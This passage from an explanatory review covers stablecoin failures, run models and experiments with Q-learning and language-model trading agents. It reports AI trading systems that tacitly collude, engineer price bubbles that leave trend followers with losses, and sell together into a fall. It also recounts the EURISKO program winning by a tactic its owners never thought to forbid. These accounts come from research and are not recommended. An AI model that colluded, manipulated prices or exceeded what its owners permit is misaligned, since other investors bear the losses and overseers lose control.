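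| Crypto reserves, redeemable at the target price | The peg holds in good conditions and breaks in poor ones |
| Algorithmic | The peg holds in good conditions and breaks in poor ones |
| Loans against extra crypto collateral, as with Dai | The peg may hold or break in most conditions |

Daily prices for 22 stablecoins over a year were broadly consistent with these predictions. The model is distinctive in accounting for the gap between the redemption value the system calculates and what the holder receives, since the token's price can fall before the holder sells it. An algorithmic or crypto-backed coin can therefore lose its peg even if its reserves look sufficient. Pongmala and colleagues point out that TerraUSD failed to recover early in its collapse, when LUNA's total value still exceeded that of all TerraUSD coins.

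Redemption fees create a similar gap, which the simplified model leaves out. *How Algorithmic Stablecoins Fail* (Kurovskiy and Rostova, 2023) shows that a coin cannot stay above $1 minus the fee, because above that price arbitrageurs would lose money by buying and redeeming it. TerraUSD's fee rose with the volume of redemptions and reached 60% during the collapse, which implies a ceiling of 40 cents. Limits on redemption can therefore break a peg long before the backing token loses all its value.

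Holders also don't all leave at once. In *A Luna-tic Stablecoin Crash* (Uhlig, 2022), waiting can be sensible because the market might return to normal at any moment. Each holder leaves when the probability that redemptions will stop passes a personal limit. Uhlig estimates that most TerraUSD holders waited until that probability was rather high. Kurovskiy and Rostova object that his model lets holders redeem for a full dollar, which the fees prevented. Holders may have waited partly to avoid those fees.

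### A spiral that makes the coin too expensive

Coins with crypto collateral can fail in the opposite direction. Klages-Mundt and Minca (2019), in *(In)Stability for the Blockchain*, model a coin like Dai, which borrowers issue against ether. If ether falls, borrowers must buy back coins to reduce their debts. But holders want to keep their coins, because a stablecoin is attractive when ether is falling. The buying pushes the coin above $1, so borrowers must give up more ether for each coin and have less collateral left when ether falls again. Klages-Mundt and Minca call this a deleveraging spiral.

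In their example, holders keep about $100 in the coin throughout, and borrowers need collateral worth at least 1.5 times the number of coins.

| Price of ether | Coins bought back | Coins outstanding | Price of the coin | Ether left as collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $85 | – | 100.6 | $0.994 | 1.80 |
| $83 | 3.1 | 97.5 | $1.026 | 1.76 |
| $82 | 4.1 | 93.4 | $1.071 | 1.71 |
| $81 | 4.6 | 88.8 | $1.126 | 1.64 |

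Ether falls by less than 5%, but borrowers have to buy back and cancel almost 12% of the coins, at an average price of about $1.08. The last two falls in ether are half the size of the first, yet they lead to larger buybacks, partly because the borrowers began with a little spare collateral, which the first fall used up.

If ether keeps falling, the spiral ends only when someone adds collateral or when holders lose confidence in the coin and sell it, which could destroy it. A speculator can also profit from making the spiral worse, by buying coins before a forced buyback and selling them afterward. This trade earns 8.3% in a variant of the example.

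Klages-Mundt and Minca also simulated 10,000 possible histories of 1,000 days each. The borrowers' approach to risk strongly affected how much the coin's price varied but had little effect on when the coin failed, which depended mostly on ether's price. Stricter risk limits could make the coin more volatile without making it safer, which suggests that more cautious borrowers, whether people or AI agents, would not be enough to keep such a coin from failing.

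The model treats all borrowers as one and takes the price of ether as given. In a large system, forced sales of ether could also lower its price, so the deleveraging spiral and the liquidation spiral described earlier could reinforce each other. The model's main prediction held up in March 2020, the year after the model first appeared, when ether's price fell by about half and borrowers had to pay premiums of around 10% for Dai. A follow-up, *While Stability Lasts* (2020), finds that only collateral whose price does not move with ether's can fully prevent the spiral. At present, the only such collateral is assets in a company's custody, which coins like Dai were meant to avoid.

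### What AI could make worse

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI amplifies old weaknesses in finance, such as heavy borrowing and the rush for cash in a crisis. The channels they list vary by paper, but four recur: speed, misaligned objectives, coordination and model monoculture.

They add speed to the run model by assuming that human investors who try to run succeed only with probability *p*, while AI traders always succeed. If a share *m* of investors are AI, the threshold below which the system fails becomes

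*θ*\* = (*c* / *g*) · [(1 − *m*)*p* + *m*]

With *c*/*g* at 0.3 and *p* at 0.5, the threshold is 0.15 if all investors are human and 0.225 if half are AI. A system with a strength of 0.2 would survive in the first case and fail in the second. The threshold rises because the AI traders' attempts to leave succeed more often, not because they are more fearful or less honest than people. The result would apply equally to a rule-based algorithm or a faster banking app. It depends heavily on how slow people are. If their attempts already succeed 95% of the time, replacing all of them with AI raises the threshold only from 0.285 to 0.3.

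Leaving first is an advantage even when people make the decisions. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites the collapse of Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed from several banks. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. He expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Authorities currently respond at human speed, and an AI that does not expect their help in time has more reason to run.

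The second channel, misaligned objectives, concerns what owners ask their systems to do. Danielsson and Uthemann describe a financial firm as maximizing profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and trying to survive on the other one. A program that sells everything on that day may be doing what its owner wants, at the expense of everyone else. A program may also find a solution its owner would have forbidden. In the 1980s, an AI program called EURISKO won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships, a tactic that kept the rest of the fleet maneuverable and that nobody had thought to rule out.

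Experience may not correct such errors in time. A typical developed country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in its details. An AI system can earn its owner's trust over years of ordinary trading while learning almost nothing about crises. Danielsson and Uthemann call this "wrong-way risk", because the system is least reliable when its decisions matter most. Human traders also have little experience of crises, but Danielsson and Uthemann think that people are better at finding new solutions, such as the "bad bank" that Sweden created in 1992 to deal with failed loans.

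AI systems can coordinate without communicating. If one system withdraws its bids, the price moves, and the others may treat this as bad news and withdraw too. Systems that keep learning could come to use such price movements as a regular cue. In the run model, this amounts to giving more weight to public information, which can make self-fulfilling runs possible again.

Model monoculture would strengthen the effect, because more firms would sell at the same trigger, which raises *k*, and fewer would be willing to buy, which raises *λ*. Danielsson adds that supervisors who use the same models as the firms will miss the same risks. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes primary monoculture, in which AI agents act alike because they are alike to begin with, from strategic monoculture, in which they adjust how alike they are in response to incentives. Using different models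 would reduce the first kind but might not prevent the second, because agents running different models can still find it profitable to sell when the others do.

The theory assumes that AI behaves as a rational agent pursuing a fixed goal. This makes the mathematics manageable, but a language-model agent may misread the news, forget its plan or copy what it has read about traders. Such mistakes could make agents' trades more varied, or more alike if the agents all make the same mistakes. In *AI and financial stability* (2025), Danielsson also doubts that kill switches would work well once firms depend on AI to function.

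### How AI could steady prices

The opposing argument is that a spiral needs more sellers than buyers, and better-informed traders will often be buyers. If forced sales push a price down 5% but the asset is worth as much as before, a trader who recognizes this can buy it and profit when the price recovers. The purchase also slows the fall. An AI would buy sooner than a person if it could distinguish forced sales from real bad news faster. Danielsson and Uthemann accept this argument for small shocks. Their model predicts fewer needless runs when private information improves, and they cite earlier research finding that algorithmic trading generally improves liquidity in normal conditions.

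Variety among traders has a similar effect. Traders who use different data, hold assets for different lengths of time and work toward different goals will disagree about when to sell, so some will be buying while others have to sell. AI could increase this variety if it let small firms develop strategies that once required a large research staff.

In the feedback formula, the size of the final fall depends heavily on whether these traders buy or sell. Suppose forced sellers again sell $1 billion for each 1% fall, and the price impact is 0.5% per $1 billion. With no AI traders, an initial fall of 1% ends at 2%. If AI traders buy $0.6 billion for each 1% fall, net sales are $0.4 billion and the fall ends at 1.25%. If they sell $0.6 billion instead, the fall reaches 5%.

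Three conditions determine which of these outcomes occurs. The first is whether traders have different information, since a thousand programs that read the same data with the same model add speed but little variety. The second is whether they can afford to hold a falling asset. A well-informed trader with five-to-one leverage may know the price is too low and still have to sell. The third is the size of the shock, because even a cautious firm will stop buying once its survival is in doubt.

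Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to reduce everyday volatility while making extreme events worse. Optimists also expect calmer prices on ordinary days, so years of quiet trading would not show which view is right. A better test would be to give many AI traders the same bad news and check whether they make the same trade, and whether they still buy when a further fall could bankrupt them.

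## Experiments with algorithms that learn by trial and error

Researchers can let learning algorithms trade against one another millions of times in a simulated market, then disturb the market and watch how the algorithms react. In several such experiments, the algorithms did not compete fully, although nobody told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. Economists call cooperation without an agreement tacit collusion. Tacit collusion affects market stability because it reduces liquidity. Some algorithms have also learned to create price bubbles.

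### How Q-learning works

All the experiments in this section use versions of Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognize, called a state, and a column for each action it can take. Each entry, or Q-value, estimates the total future profit from taking that action in that state and choosing the best actions afterward. Here is an invented table for a trader that recognizes two states.

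| Last period's price | Trade cautiously | Trade aggressively |
|---|---|---|
| Close to normal | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Far from normal | 17.0 | 18.0 |

Most of the time, the algorithm picks the action with the highest Q-value in its current row. After each trade it updates the entry it has just used:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) · old *Q* + *α* · (profit + *ρ* · best *Q* in the next state)

The learning rate, *α*, is the weight the algorithm gives to the latest result. The discount factor, *ρ*, is the value of a profit in the next period relative to the same profit now. If *ρ* is 0.95, earning 1 in every period is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95), or 20.

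Suppose *α* is 0.01 and the last price was close to normal. A cautious trade that earns 1 and keeps the price close to normal leaves its Q-value at 20. An aggressive trade earns 1.5 but pushes the price far from normal, where the best Q-value is only 18. Its new Q-value is

0.99 × 19 + 0.01 × (1.5 + 0.95 × 18) = 18.996

The Q-value falls even though the trade earned more than a cautious one, because the formula also accounts for the worse state that follows. If this outcome kept repeating, the Q-value would settle at 18.6. The calculation doesn't require an explanation of why that state is worse.

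To discover better actions, the algorithm sometimes explores, which means choosing an action at random. The probability of exploring usually decays over time:

*ε* = *e*^(−*βt*)

Here *t* is the number of periods so far and *β* sets the speed of the decay. If *β* is 0.00008, the algorithm explores 20% of the time after 20,000 periods and 0.03% of the time after 100,000. By then it rarely tries actions with low Q-values, so a wrong estimate can become permanent.

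### Profits between competition and a cartel

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, used Q-learning algorithms as speculators in a simulated market. In the main version, two speculators know exactly what an asset will be worth at the end of the period. They trade alongside three other kinds of participant:

- Noise traders buy and sell at random.
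- Information-insensitive investors buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above, whatever the news.
- A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders and sets a price, trying to limit both its inventory and its pricing errors.

Each period has a new asset, similar to an option about to expire. A speculator's state consists of the current asset value and the previous period's value and price. With 3,100 states and 15 possible order sizes, the speculator's table has 46,500 entries.

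Dou and colleagues compared the speculators' profits with two benchmarks. Let *d* be the gap between the asset's true value and its long-run average, and let *λ* be the price impact of each unit ordered. If both speculators order *x*, the price moves by 2*λx* and each expects to earn

*x* · (*d* − 2*λx*)

A cartel would maximize this by choosing *x* = *d*/(4*λ*). Competing speculators each order more, *d*/(3*λ*), because neither considers how its orders worsen the other's price.

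| | Price movement, as a share of the gap | Profit of each speculator |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 67% | *d*² / (9*λ*) |
| Cartel | 50% | *d*² / (8*λ*) |

A cartel of two therefore earns only 12.5% more than two competitors. In a market with little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors, the algorithms captured about three quarters of that extra profit, earning about 10% more than competitors would.

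Collusion increases pricing errors proportionally more than it increases profit. In the formulas above, when profit is three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel's, the price moves 58% of the gap. The remaining error is 42% of the gap, a quarter more than the 33% under competition. Dou and colleagues found that more collusion meant lower liquidity, less informative prices and larger pricing errors. Almost all of the speculators' profit came from the information-insensitive investors, who would still have lost about nine tenths as much if the speculators had competed.

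Profits were highest when there was very little noise trading or a great deal of it. At levels in between, profits in the working paper were smaller but still above the competitive level. Goldstein, however, describes the outcome at those levels as not collusive in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*.

### Punishment and bad luck

When there was little noise, the algorithms learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy. Each speculator trades cautiously as long as the last price suggests that the other did too. If the price moves too far, both trade aggressively for a while. This punishment lowers both their profits, so each has a reason to keep trading cautiously.

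The algorithms learned this without reasoning about each other. Early on, when they traded at random, aggressive trades earned the most. Once both speculators always traded aggressively, those trades earned less and their Q-values fell. Occasional exploration then showed that cautious trades earned more after a moderate price movement. Cautious trades kept the next price movement moderate too, so the pattern reinforced itself.

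Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected order to the noise trading after the algorithms had finished learning. An order of 0.25% of a speculator's typical trade had no effect on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the speculators trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts. When the researchers forced one speculator to trade aggressively for a single period, it gained at the other's expense, and then both traded aggressively and lost money. Removing the previous price from the algorithms' states eliminated the extra profit, which is good evidence that the trigger caused that profit.

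When prices are very noisy, they reveal too little about the other speculator for a trigger to work. The algorithms still traded cautiously, but this came from a bias in how they learned. Suppose that aggressive trading earns 1 per period on average and cautious trading 0.95, that the algorithm's estimates of both start out correct, and that only the current period's profit counts. If an aggressive trade happens to lose 20, the estimate for aggressive trading drops to 0.79. Caution now looks better, so the algorithm stops trading aggressively and rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. If the trade earns 22 instead, the estimate rises to 1.21, the algorithm keeps trading aggressively, and later results bring the estimate back toward 1.

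Good and bad luck therefore have unequal effects, which count more against aggressive trades because those trades are larger. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, and contrast the "artificial stupidity" behind it with the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger. In noisy markets, neither speculator reacted to an unexpected order or to the other's aggressive trade. Over-pruning also appeared at any noise level when there were few information-insensitive investors.

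This bias raises the speculators' profits only because their caution happens to help them both. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a different game, a similar bias led Q-learning investors to run on a sound fund.

### Bubbles made by algorithms that plan

Dou, Goldstein and Ji's second experiment is more directly relevant to crashes. They gave each speculator's algorithm a planning module to predict how its trades would affect later prices. The simulated market also included trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with a limited ability to trade against mispricing.

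The speculators learned to buy together after good news, push the price above the asset's fundamental value and then sell together. In an invented example, good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110, and the speculators buy at an average of $108. Trend followers join in and push the price to $118. The speculators sell at an average of $114 as the price falls back to $110, so they earn $6 a share instead of the $2 they would have earned without the bubble. The trend followers who bought near the top lose money.

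*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why such cooperation should be difficult. Once a bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others, and if no large bubble forms, it is hard to punish a speculator who stopped cooperating. The algorithms overcame both problems by combining several price triggers. They could also do the reverse, pushing a price too low and then buying back.

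Goldstein (2026) describes the price reversal as crash-like. If the trend followers had borrowed to buy, the reversal could trigger margin calls and a selling spiral. However, the speculators created bubbles only when trend following was strong, and the result also depends on the limits on arbitrageurs. A real market may have enough traders able and willing to sell at $118 to stop the bubble early.

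### Market makers that fail to undercut each other

Market makers that learn by trial and error can also charge too much, even if they have no means of punishing each other. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) had two Q-learning market makers quote prices to a million clients, one after another, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Each client wants to buy one share, which is worth either 0 or 4 with equal probability. The client values the share at its worth plus a random personal amount, and the market makers know neither number. The client buys at the lower quote if it is below this valuation, and the market makers split the sale if their quotes are equal.

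The competitive price is 2.68. It is higher than the share's average value of 2 because clients are more likely to buy when the share is worth 4, an effect economists call adverse selection. The algorithms' final price averaged 4.97 and was above the competitive price in all 1,000 runs. The algorithms had no memory of earlier prices or trades on which to base a punishment, so this was not a price-trigger strategy.

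The algorithms did not learn that undercutting is more profitable. If both market makers quote 5, each earns 0.30 per client on average, but one that lowers its quote to 4.9 wins every sale and earns 0.59. This is hard to learn because an algorithm gets only one result at a time, and the results vary widely.

| Result of quoting 4.9 | Probability | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| The client does not buy | 70% | 0 |
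| The client buys a share worth 4 | 21% | 0.9 |
| The client buys a share worth 0 | 8% | 4.9 |

The standard deviation of this profit is about 1.3, more than twice the average. It would take roughly 85 trials before the average was likely to be two standard errors above 0.30. Random exploration gives each price about 90 trials, but most of them come early, when the other market maker is still changing its quotes. When Colliard and colleagues fixed one market maker's quote at 5, the other learned to quote 4.9, but only after about 46,000 clients.

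The difficulty of learning to undercut also explains how the market makers' margin, their average profit per share sold, changes with conditions. In standard theory, two market makers are enough to bring this margin close to zero in every case.

| Change in the market | Margin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' personal valuations vary more | Rises | Profits are noisier |
| The share's value varies more | Rises | Profits are noisier |
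| Clients know more about the share's value | Falls | Profits are less noisy |
| More market makers compete | Falls gradually | Undercutting brings a larger and clearer gain |
| The smallest price step shrinks from 1 to 0.1 | Rises | Each price gets fewer trials |

Colliard and colleagues note that Brogaard and Garriott (2019) found a similar gradual fall in spreads when high-frequency market makers entered the Canadian stock market. Smaller price steps lowered the margin if the algorithms also explored more, so that each price got the same number of trials.

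More exploration generally led to more competitive prices, but the algorithms' owners have little reason to want it. Exploring means making some bad trades, and an algorithm that learns to undercut its rival eventually leads the rival to cut prices too. In an extension where the owners chose the settings, they kept exploration low.

The algorithms raised their quotes much faster than they lowered them, which is the finding most relevant to market stress. After the algorithms had finished learning, Colliard and colleagues made the share's value more variable for 1,000 clients. The spread rose from about 3 to almost 4 within a few hundred clients and came down only gradually afterward. When they made the value less variable, the spread did not change. Losses lower the Q-value of the current quote until another quote has a higher one, while unexpected profits raise the current quote's Q-value,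 so the algorithm keeps it. In a crash, market makers like these could raise the cost of trading quickly and take a long time to lower it.

### From simulations to real markets

People in laboratory experiments may act differently than they would outside the laboratory. Goldstein argues that this worry is much smaller with algorithms, which cannot distinguish a simulation from a real market. This is a good argument about the algorithm itself, because being observed does not change how a table of Q-values works. But the simulated market may still differ from a real one in ways that change what the algorithm learns.

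One difference between the collusion experiment and real markets is training time. The speculators needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy, which would take between 3 and 8,500 years at one period per second during stock exchange hours. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train algorithms in simulated markets before using them. This solves the problem of time, but two funds that train separately may learn different triggers, or none that work against an algorithm they didn't train with. The experiment shows what happens when algorithms learn together for a long time in a market whose basic conditions never change.

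The algorithms are also far simpler than the best available. It is unclear whether better ones would compete more. Dou and colleagues found that more memory strengthened collusion through price triggers, and the planning algorithms learned a more harmful strategy than the basic ones. But an algorithm with a model of the market makers' game could calculate that undercutting is profitable without trying it 85 times.

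The number of competitors probably matters more. Both collusion experiments had two learning algorithms in their main version, and collusion weakened as researchers added more. Traders who do not learn by trial and error can also enter real markets. A person who noticed two market makers quoting 5 could write a rule-based algorithm that always quotes 4.9 and take all their business. Collusion is therefore more plausible in markets with few traders and high barriers to entry than in popular shares.

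The experiments show that tacit collusion among learning algorithms is possible, but not how common it is in real markets. Trading data cannot yet answer that question because, as Goldstein points out, researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms. They could look for signs of collusion, such as spreads that rise quickly and fall slowly, but sellers of ordinary goods often change prices this way too. The British survey described earlier found few firms with highly autonomous agents of any kind, which suggests that such collusion is not yet widespread in Britain.

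### Collusion without communication or intent

Regulators usually look for messages between traders or other evidence of a shared plan, because they assume people can rarely sustain collusion without communicating. The simulated speculators exchange no messages and have no instruction to cooperate, and their owners have no plan to collude. Each program contains a standard learning formula and a table of numbers, and tries to maximize its own profit. Rules that require proof of communication or intent would therefore not cover their collusion, though other rules on trading conduct may still apply.

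Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, so algorithms can't collude without agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behavior instead. By their definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would by competing and each could gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by deviating from that behavior. Brown's objection is more persuasive for over-pruning, where the algorithms fail to learn a better strategy, than for price triggers, where they punish aggressive trading. Other investors pay for the higher profits in both cases.

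A regulator with access to the programs could repeat the experiment with an unexpected order and check for punishment. This test would not detect over-pruning, which produces no reaction. To find over-pruning, the regulator would have to estimate what competitive traders would have earned, which is much harder in a real market than in a simulation. Restricting the algorithms' memory could stop them from using price triggers, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could also make over-pruning worse.

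## Experiments with language-model trading agents

Unlike a Q-learning algorithm, a language-model agent can trade sensibly from the start, because its model was trained on a great deal of text about economics. In some experiments such agents traded more calmly than Q-learning algorithms or people, but in others most of them sold at the same time and made a crash much deeper. Much of the difference probably comes from what information the agents had about the asset's value.

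### A run on an investment fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, compared the two kinds of AI in a version of the run problem described earlier. Fifty investors each hold one share in a fund. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem it now for 1 or stay until the fund's investments pay out, and the other 20 always stay. The fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to raise 1 of cash, so each redemption leaves less for those who remain. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives

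2*θ* · (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

where *θ*, which lies between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments.

When *θ* is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. Redeeming is best whatever the others do if *θ* is below 0.5, and staying is best whatever they do if *θ* is above about 0.77.

The Q-learning investors all redeemed when *θ* was below 0.558 and all stayed when it was above. Anand and colleagues then added default risk by making *θ* the probability that the fund pays out at all. This left the average payoff unchanged, but the Q-learning investors now redeemed until *θ* reached about 0.85. At 0.8, each received 1 by redeeming but would have earned 1.6 on average if all had stayed.

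The investors had learned from defaults to avoid staying. With a learning rate of 0.1, each default cuts the estimated value of staying by a tenth, so five in a row reduce an estimate of 1.6 to less than 1. At a 20% chance of default, the probability of five in a row is about 1 in 3,000, but training lasted 500,000 rounds. In the simulations with *θ* at 0.8, the investors first learned to stay and later drifted back to redeeming. The bias resembles the over-pruning that made speculators trade cautiously, except that here it lowers the investors' own profits.

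Anand and colleagues used 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 as the language-model investors, all with the same instructions. None redeemed when *θ* was above 0.77, and default risk made almost no difference, because the model calculated average payoffs instead of learning from losses. Between 0.5 and 0.77, the copies made different predictions. Some predicted that everyone would stay, some predicted that the others would redeem to be safe, and some treated both choices as equally likely. At 0.55, staying stops being worthwhile once 13.3 others redeem, and the copies calculated this threshold accurately, with an average answer of 13.6. Their predictions differed because the game has two possible outcomes in this range and the instructions favor neither.

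Giving each copy its own private estimate of *θ*, accurate to within 0.05, led all 30 to reason that investors would redeem if their estimates were below a certain threshold. Because their estimates differed, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed when *θ* was 0.55.

Anand and colleagues extend these insights to bank runs, currency attacks and stablecoin runs. The game fits a reserve-backed coin fairly well, since early redeemers can collect a full dollar while the others share what is left, but it fits an algorithmic coin less well because redeemers receive backing tokens instead of cash. In a variant where the fund could run out of cash and leave some redeemers with nothing, the Q-learning investors redeemed until *θ* was about 0.95. The researchers did not run that variant with language models.

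### When shared behavior helps and when it harms

The fund game has no market price for the agents to move. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market for a single asset whose true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 a third of the way through and drops to $90 after two thirds. The language-model agents see recent prices, their own holdings and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. They trade alongside noise traders and a market maker. In each run, all the agents use the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

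The average gap between the price and the true value fell steadily as agents replaced noise traders. In markets without noise traders, the gap was about $1.33 with Gemini, $1.69 with Haiku and $2.10 with Sonnet. Gemini's gap was smallest because it placed the largest orders when the price was wrong.

This result is weak evidence that language models would steady a real market, because the agents had a roughly accurate estimate of the asset's value. A rule-based algorithm that bought below the estimate and sold above it would also have pushed the price toward the true value.

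Ross and colleagues then gave every agent the same misleading commentary, which claimed that the estimate was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the pricing error rose to five to seven times its level in a market with only noise traders. The share of orders that pushed the price toward the true value fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. Commentary that pointed in different directions did not have these effects. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, did worst. This fits the paper's title, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

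Using a variety of models might not help much. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and value could explain. What remained was correlated across models, and more strongly between more capable ones. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. If this remaining part has variance *σ*² for one model and an average correlation of *ρ* between models, the variance of the average over *N* models is

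*ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N*

Adding models shrinks only the second term. Ross and colleagues estimated *σ*² at 0.021 and *ρσ*² at 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would offset one another only about as well as two independent models would.

The correlation may be less worrying than it sounds. The remaining part of the trades includes sensible responses to price trends and analysts' views, so some of the correlation could come from models making the same good decisions. The statistical evidence for the link with capability is also weaker than 21 independent comparisons would provide, because the 21 pairs come from just seven models, each of which appears in six pairs.

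### Agents that sell into a fall

Wang and Saxena studied agents that had no estimate of the asset's value. They began by rating 15 published designs for trading agents on four measures of robustness.

| Measure | What a robust agent would do | Designs with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Crash foresight | Detect warning signs, such as rising volatility | 5 |
| Reaction | Stop risky orders without waiting for the language model | 3 |
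| Loss containment | Enforce fixed limits on losses and positions | 6 |
| Recovery | Adapt its strategy after a crash | 7 |

No design earned full credit on any measure. The ratings cover what the papers describe, so a firm using one of these designs may have added its own controls. But none of the seven code releases enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model. Reaction time was another weakness. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest setup, and a flash crash can be nearly over by then.

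To find out what harm these gaps could cause, Wang and Saxena asked three models to trade a position of 300 shares in 108 situations. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek V4 Flash usually sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and did so in 89% of decisions after a 6% fall. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired the shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money. When the situation included bad news about the company, Luna sold in 77% of decisions and the other two sold in all of them, almost always the whole position.

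Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents traded with these measured probabilities, each deciding once every four minutes. The asset is worth $100, and human-like value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price falls below that. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the price should fall by about 200/80, or $2.50, before the value traders are buying as fast as the program sells. In the simulation it fell 2.6%. A larger program that sold 220,000 shares in five minutes lowered the price by 9.2%, roughly the size of the 2010 Flash Crash.

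| Agents in the market | Deepest fall, smaller program | Deepest fall, larger program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 using Luna | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 using Gemini | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 400 using DeepSeek | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The 400 agents together hold 120,000 shares. If they all sell within one four-minute cycle, they add 500 shares a second to the sales that the value traders must absorb. Faster agents made the price fall further. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute, the larger program lowered the price by 35.9%, because more agents sold before the price could recover.

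The agents also overreacted to accurate bad news. When the asset's value fell by 8%, they pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners lost more than investors who held their shares. False news can trigger the same selling, so people could use it to manipulate such agents into causing a crash.

Two automatic controls stopped the agents from deepening either fall. One froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp drop, and the other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. Both took effect without waiting for the language model. When Wang and Saxena replaced the trading stop with a stop-loss, which sells the position at a 3% loss, the stop-losses set off a selling spiral, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

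A circuit breaker modeled on the one US exchanges use for individual stocks helped less, reducing the 17.3% fall to 12.9%. However, the order freeze also interrupted calm markets, 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. All the agents in the simulation had the same controls. If only one firm in a real market adopted these controls, they would limit that firm's sales but probably have little effect on the price.

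### Do language models herd less than people?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, tested whether language models herd, meaning that they ignore their own information to follow the crowd. Traders who all sell at once without copying one another are not herding in this sense. Hansen and Lee used language models to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. An asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and chooses whether to buy, sell or do nothing. In a second version, there may be no news, in which case the asset stays at 50.

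| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal, news certain | 46% | 61% |
| Followed their own signal, news uncertain | 51% | 97% |
| Herded, news uncertain | 6% | 0% |

The figures for language models are averages over four models from 2024 and early 2025, whose behavior differed widely. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37%.

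Ignoring earlier trades was often a mistake, because in the uncertain version the market maker adjusts the price too slowly and a trader can sometimes profit by following them. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 30 if its own signal was bad, and chose to sell in that case. It had ignored the earlier purchases, which implied a value of 83 even with a bad signal.

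When Hansen and Lee gave the models guidance on maximizing profit, herding rose from 0% to 47% of decisions and the average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0. A trading firm would have good reason to give its agents similar guidance, so the low rate of herding may not hold in commercial use.

The color of a signal also affected how the models traded. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, they followed their signals 99% of the time. Reversing the colors reduced this to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions they traded against both signals. Hansen and Lee take this as a sign that the models have picked up human intuitions and biases. Models that learned the same associations could make the same mistakes at the same time.

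Evidence on bubbles is also mixed. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language-model traders showed biases common in human investors, that these biases together produced familiar market patterns, and that changing the prompt could steady prices. Hansen and Lee, by contrast, cite a 2025 experiment by Henning and colleagues in which language models kept prices close to the asset's fundamental value. Differences between models may explain some of the disagreement, since *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that behavior varied substantially across model families and market roles.

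A more important gap, as *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out, is that no experiment had tested whether agents herd more under stress. Wang and Saxena's results show that some agents sell together in a crash, but those agents had no private signals to ignore, so they were not herding in the narrower sense.

### Project Logos

Central banks are building a simulated market of their own to study such questions. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) is a collaboration between the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will compare language-model agents with rule-based algorithms as both manage portfolios under controlled conditions. The project has five aims, according to BIS:

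- observe how language-model agents behave in market-like settings
- compare them with rule-based agents
- identify what makes their behavior correlated
- examine whether they amplify shocks under stress and uncertainty
- explore interventions that could change their behavior

BIS announced the project on June 4, 2026, and lists it as ongoing. It plans to produce a proof of concept and a report. The comparison with rule-based agents should help separate the effects of language models from those of automation in general, which most of the experiments above cannot do. Because the agents will be portfolio managers, the project may reveal more about how they shift money between assets than about crashes that last a few minutes.

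### Why the results differ

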